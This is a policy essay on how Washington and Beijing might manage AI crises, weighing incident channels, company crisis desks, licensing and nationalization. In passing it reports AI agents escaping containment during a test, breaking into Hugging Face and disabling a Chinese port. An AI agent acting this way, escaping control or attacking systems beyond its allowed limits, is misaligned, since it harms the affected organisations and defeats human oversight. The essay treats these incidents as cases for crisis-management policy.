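Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, thinks the channel has value even though the two governments distrust each other, because they only need to acknowledge that they share certain vulnerabilities. He told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first mechanism between the two countries aimed specifically at managing AI crises. He would add designated contacts, an agreed way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures to help each side establish facts and intentions early.

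The Cold War supports Sun's view of trust. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, while still aiming missiles at each other. The Belgrade bombing is evidence against that view, because distrust kept Beijing from accepting a true explanation. Perhaps governments can build a line without trust but need some for the most difficult messages. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was more cautious than Sun and told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust.

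Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that a notification system is easy to achieve and could build confidence, but he doubts whether the two governments would use it effectively. He also expects it to do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

Harjani's doubt is hard to answer before the first emergency, but regular use of a channel would be a good sign. In their commentary *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Russian and American officers still exchange routine notices of missile launches, so they know whom to call and what a normal message looks like. Officials get no such practice if a line goes unused for three years and its first message reports a blackout.

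How often governments use the channel will depend on the threshold for an alert. A low threshold would produce regular messages about minor lapses, so officials would get into the habit of using the channel. It would also give each government a running list of the other side's weak points, and companies would resent appearing on it. A high threshold would protect secrets, but officials would argue over whether an incident was serious enough to report while it got worse. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The EconoTimes article also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggested that cooperation might start with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

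Lim and Kok point out that the private sector is also missing. The AI passages in the two September texts set no duties for companies. They don't require OpenAI to tell Washington about an escaped agent in time for Washington to tell Beijing, or DeepSeek to answer when Beijing asks about one of its models. If the new line were used for the first time today, the official who took the call would have to find out which company was involved and might not be able to reach anyone there.

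## How could companies be brought into crisis management, and at what cost?

An official who receives the first call on the AI incident channel will then need to call someone at the company. Governments could involve companies in several ways, from asking for notice before each major launch to taking over the company.

### Notice before a launch

A company could tell its home government about a major release in advance, and the government could pass the notice to the rival state. The 1988 agreement on missile launches works in much the same way, except that the government giving notice owns the missile. An AI notice might give the release date, the model's scores on agreed tests of dangerous skills and whether the weights would be open. It could leave out how the company built the model, just as a notice of a submarine missile launch gives the launch area only as a quarter of an ocean.

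The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 is the American half of this arrangement. OpenAI put its Astra model through the review, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "productive process," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). There is no public sign that Washington passes any results to Beijing, and even a close ally can be left out. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let a British safety institute test its latest model. People in Britain feared that only Washington would see new models early. The administration has also kept its security framework for AI secret, so a foreign official could not tell what passing the American review meant.

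To give advance notice of a launch, a company would have to disclose the date and a set of test scores. This information is valuable to competitors, and the Chinese government could pass it to DeepSeek. Launch dates also slip, so a company would either send many corrections or hold a finished product until the date it had given.

An accurate notice can also alarm the government that receives it. If Washington had told Beijing about Mythos a month early, Chinese officials would have spent another month worrying about a model they could not use. The notice would have helped more if it had included practical information, such as a list of flaws the model had found in Chinese-made software.

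Advance notice of model releases cannot cover a leak or a runaway AI agent, because companies don't plan these events. It would also not cover any model that a company builds only for its own use.

### A company desk in the crisis team

A government could instead give each leading AI company a permanent place in its crisis team. The company would send an engineer with a security clearance, on call day and night, who could search the company's records and order a model shut down. Telephone companies have done something similar. In 1984, after the breakup of AT&T's monopoly, the US government opened a National Coordinating Center where company staff worked beside officials to restore service in emergencies.

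The desk might be most useful for asking every company, after a strange intrusion, whether its own systems were responsible. After Hugging Face announced its breach, OpenAI needed another four days to recognize the attackers as its own agents. A desk that sent the details to every company on the first day might have saved most of that time.

Drills would test whether the arrangement works. In June 2024 CISA brought together more than fifty specialists from government and industry to practice responding to an AI security incident. A drill for an international crisis could begin with a mock call from Beijing and measure how long the team took to find the AI agent, stop it and draft a reply. OpenAI has suggested that policymakers start considering "model containment playbooks," which the team could write and rehearse.

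In the earlier five-step example, a warning got through about 33 percent of the time. If a desk raised the chance of success at two of the steps, the company's report to its government and the government's decision to warn Beijing, from 80 to 95 percent each, a warning would get through about 46 percent of the time. The company would still have to notice the problem and understand it.

Companies would dislike sharing a crisis desk with competitors and describing their own failures in front of them. Government lawyers might dislike the desk too, because knowing about an AI's escape brings legal responsibility. A Chinese analyst who learned that OpenAI had staff on the White House crisis team would probably take it as proof that the company worked for the state.

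A desk also covers only the companies that have one. A start-up with a strong model might not have one, and the thousands of people who run copies of open-weight models would not. If a criminal in a third country used such a copy to attack a Chinese bank, every engineer at the desk could truthfully say that their company had not carried out the attack.

### Companies that talk to foreign governments themselves

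Companies could also speak directly to foreign officials or to laboratories in the rival country. Researchers already do this. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing that April to discuss how people might lose control of advanced AI. Kelly, a retired FBI agent, presented a method he and his colleagues had borrowed from intelligence work for spotting early signs of danger. The three Americans spoke at two public forums, but valued their private conversations with researchers, officials and people from industry at least as much. Such meetings cannot stop a runaway agent, but they give people on each side someone to contact.

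In July 2026 Altman proposed an international forum on AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he modeled it on aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had just met world leaders at a G7 summit in France.

Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the United Nations Security Council on September 23, at its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Under Amodei's plan, countries would start with small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are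 quietly talking AI guardrails*). Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports, and secure government and private channels for sharing those reports (ABC News 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*).

The executives' own government turned them down. Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States rejected global attempts to regulate AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain the technology with a new global structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, sided with the executives.

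In private, the White House's position was closer to that of the companies. Three days before the Council met, Bessent had proposed what became the AI incident channel, which Roytburg compares to Amodei's alert system. Amodei wanted his system to cover every country and include verification, while Bessent offered the channel to one rival.

Both executives also promised to slow their releases if safety required it. A foreign official has little reason to rely on these promises. ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

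The Paris Call of November 9, 2026, came closest to a joint commitment by companies and governments. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting. In the text, found in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control," including during training and internal use. The signers also commit to sharing information and giving early warning, and they call rapid alert systems "essential."

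The declaration's wording on alerts then becomes vaguer. The signers "recognize the value" of companies and governments sharing timely information about serious incidents, both among themselves and with each other. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Nobody has to report anything by a set deadline. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

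The list of signers changed within about a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that the statement was still open. The Dutch copy lists nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, without the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Bessent took part in the discussion but did not sign. The United States and China, the two governments that most need to warn each other, are therefore outside the arrangement, although two of the American companies most likely to have something to report are in it.

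These contacts risk letting companies run their own foreign policy. In Singapore, Anthropic's staff turned down the Chinese request for Mythos, and the White House seems to have heard only later. That answer suited Washington, but another company might agree to such a request, especially if Beijing offered access to the Chinese market in return. The Logan Act, an American law of 1799, forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments in disputes with the United States, but no court has ever convicted anyone under it. Altman himself told the Council that such decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone."

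A rival may also mistake a private conversation for an official one. On October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet intelligence officer Aleksandr Feklisov met John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, at a Washington restaurant. Scali came away with terms for a settlement, and Kennedy's advisers took them for a message from Khrushchev. Historians later found no sign that Moscow had authorized the offer, and each man said that the other had suggested the terms. The mistake did no harm because the terms were close to what both leaders wanted. An engineer at OpenAI who told a friend at a Chinese laboratory that an escaped agent was "handled" could mislead a government just as easily, and that mistake might do harm.

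Direct contact would help most with technical questions, such as how to recognize a particular agent's traffic. It would not help with incidents that the company had not noticed, or with those that came from a company not involved in the contact. Competitors that agreed to delay their launches might also break antitrust law.

### Licensing and supervision, as in space

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party." No AI agreement treats private companies this way. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which in the early 1960s wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies such as AT&T, whose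 Telstar satellite was launched in July 1962.

Each state carries this out through its own laws. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private launches. It checks whether a launch would endanger the public or conflict with national security or foreign policy, and whether the company has enough insurance. It has up to 180 days to decide. Its inspectors then watch the company's operations, and it can ground a rocket after an accident. Other agencies license radio frequencies and cameras that photograph the Earth.

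China has already used Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to complain about an American company. In July and October 2021, the Chinese space station moved to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites. That December, China protested to the United Nations and reminded the United States that states bear responsibility for their companies in space. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of a collision and knew of no attempt by China to make contact beforehand. Chinese officials said they had sent several emails and received no answer. The treaty established which government had to respond to the protest, but it did not ensure that the two sides could communicate before one was needed.

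In the case of the Chinese port disabled by an American company's agents, a similar rule for AI would let China hold the United States responsible without proving that officials had known about the test, if the rule were read as Article VI usually is. It would also remove an agency's incentive to know as little as possible, because ignorance would no longer protect the agency.

The leading American companies have asked for the domestic half of such a system. Amodei wants mandatory testing by third parties and thinks the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. He compares models to aircraft, which independent testers examine before they fly and which are grounded if they fail, according to the Toda Peace Institute. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers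 be required to disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules, with common testing requirements and clear incident reporting. These proposals cover companies' obligations to their own government. Article VI adds that government's obligations to other countries, and taxpayers would have to cover any resulting costs.

Licensing would be much harder to apply to AI than to rocket launches. A rocket launch is a single, visible event at one of a few sites. An AI model goes through training, internal tests, limited trials and release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test. A license that covered only releases would not have applied to that test. AI development also moves faster, and at the rate of major releases in 2026, a company that waited 180 days for a licensing decision could have three newer models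 ready by then.

Licensing would also make each launch look official. If an American agency had approved Mythos, Beijing would have known that Washington wanted the model to exist. A license could include terms that reassure a rival, such as a promise to share certain flaws, but the rival would have to believe that officials were enforcing them.

A company can also ignore the regulator. In December 2017 the American start-up Swarm Technologies failed to get approval for four satellites because officials feared that they were too small to track. It launched them on an Indian rocket a month later. The government fined the company $900,000, but nobody could bring the satellites back. If a developer published a model's weights without permission, its government could likewise punish it but not recall the weights. A licensing system also would not cover thefts, and it could restrict few boasts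 because American courts strongly protect what companies say.

### Taking the companies over

The Cold War agreements worked because governments owned the weapons, so an obvious remedy is for governments to own the AI. A president could then order a test to stop and promise a foreign leader that it would not resume. Engineers who found an escaped agent would report it up a chain of command, without first asking a lawyer whether to tell anyone outside the company. Chief executives could not announce a breakthrough during a standoff to please investors.

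Partial ownership is a milder option. In 1914 the British government bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to secure fuel for its navy. It appointed two directors who could veto decisions on matters such as foreign and naval policy, and promised not to interfere in ordinary business. A president might want the same veto over an AI company's launches. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Trump showed interest in government stakes in the leading AI companies in June 2026, after his administration had taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

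Britain's stake in the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company created a problem much later. When Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, it took property from a company that the British state mostly owned. Britain sent warships, organized a boycott of Iranian oil and considered an invasion. It might have defended a purely private company too, but state ownership made it harder to treat the dispute as commercial.

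An article in the Cairo Review expects Washington to increase its control over AI companies in stages. Officials would first demand to see what the companies are doing, then attach conditions to access and release, and then bring the companies into classified work. Seizure would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis broke out. The article lists four things that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, a training run that regulators discover too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. An outright takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the constitution, and a new owner would have to sort out the companies' computing and energy contracts.

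Beijing has less need to seize its AI companies, because it can already steer them. The Cairo Review argues that a blunt takeover could drive away the engineers who make the Chinese laboratories good. The same might happen in California, where researchers unwilling to work for the government could join a competitor abroad.

The main objection to nationalizing an AI company is that a rival would see it, with some reason, as mobilization for war. President Wilson took over the American railroads in December 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War, because the private companies could not move enough troops and supplies. Japan's purchase of the Senkaku Islands in 2012 showed that state ownership can provoke a rival even when the government intends to reduce tension. The timing would probably make matters worse, since a government is most likely to seize an AI company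 during an emergency in which its rival already fears an attack.

Under the earlier formula for the control dilemma, a takeover could still reassure Beijing if Beijing feared a reckless company more than it feared Washington. That balance of fears is unlikely during a standoff over Taiwan.

State ownership would not end accidents, and any escape by an AI system from a state laboratory's tests would legally count as an act of the state. A rival state would also lose what it now learns from commercial products.

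### How the options compare

| Option | Speed in an emergency | Credibility to the rival | Commercial secrecy | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | No help once something has gone wrong | Grows if the notices prove accurate | The rival learns dates and test scores | Useful once, before publication |
| Company desk | Best, perhaps within hours | Depends on the accuracy of the messages it helps to write | Competitors and officials hear about failures | Engineers can advise but cannot recall copies |
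| Direct contact | Quick only between people who already know each other | Limited, because a company cannot bind its government | The company chooses what to reveal | Reaches the developer but not most users |
| Licensing and supervision | Slow to approve, quick to halt a closed model | Clear about who is responsible, but makes launches look official | Regulators see a great deal | Can prevent publication but cannot supervise copies |
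| Nationalization | Quick if the chain of command works | Promises mean more, intentions look worse | State secrecy replaces company secrecy | Can end future releases only |

A company desk looks like the best place to start. It deals with some of the longest delays, needs no agreement with Beijing, and could be closed if it did not work. It would also make advance notice more reliable, because the same people could confirm what a launch involved. Licensing would do more to make a government answerable, but an international system would take years to negotiate, and Washington has for now rejected even a domestic one. Nationalization has the largest risks and would be the hardest to reverse.

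Almost all useful precautions for open-weight models have to be taken before publication. A developer could test the model for dangerous skills, tell its government, and give the people who maintain important software a few weeks to fix the flaws the model can exploit. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei supports mandatory testing of all capable models, open or closed, but opposes a ban on open weights and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." The Paris Call acknowledges the danger that users may remove a model's safeguards, but the developers' promise to shut down models applies only to those they control, which excludes every downloaded copy.

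Holding models back can itself harm security. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, defended open models before the Security Council by saying that his staff had relied on a Chinese one during the July attack. China would also have to apply any such delay to its own developers, whose open models it promotes abroad. It might agree to a delay of a few weeks if American companies used the time to share the flaws their closed models had found in Chinese software.
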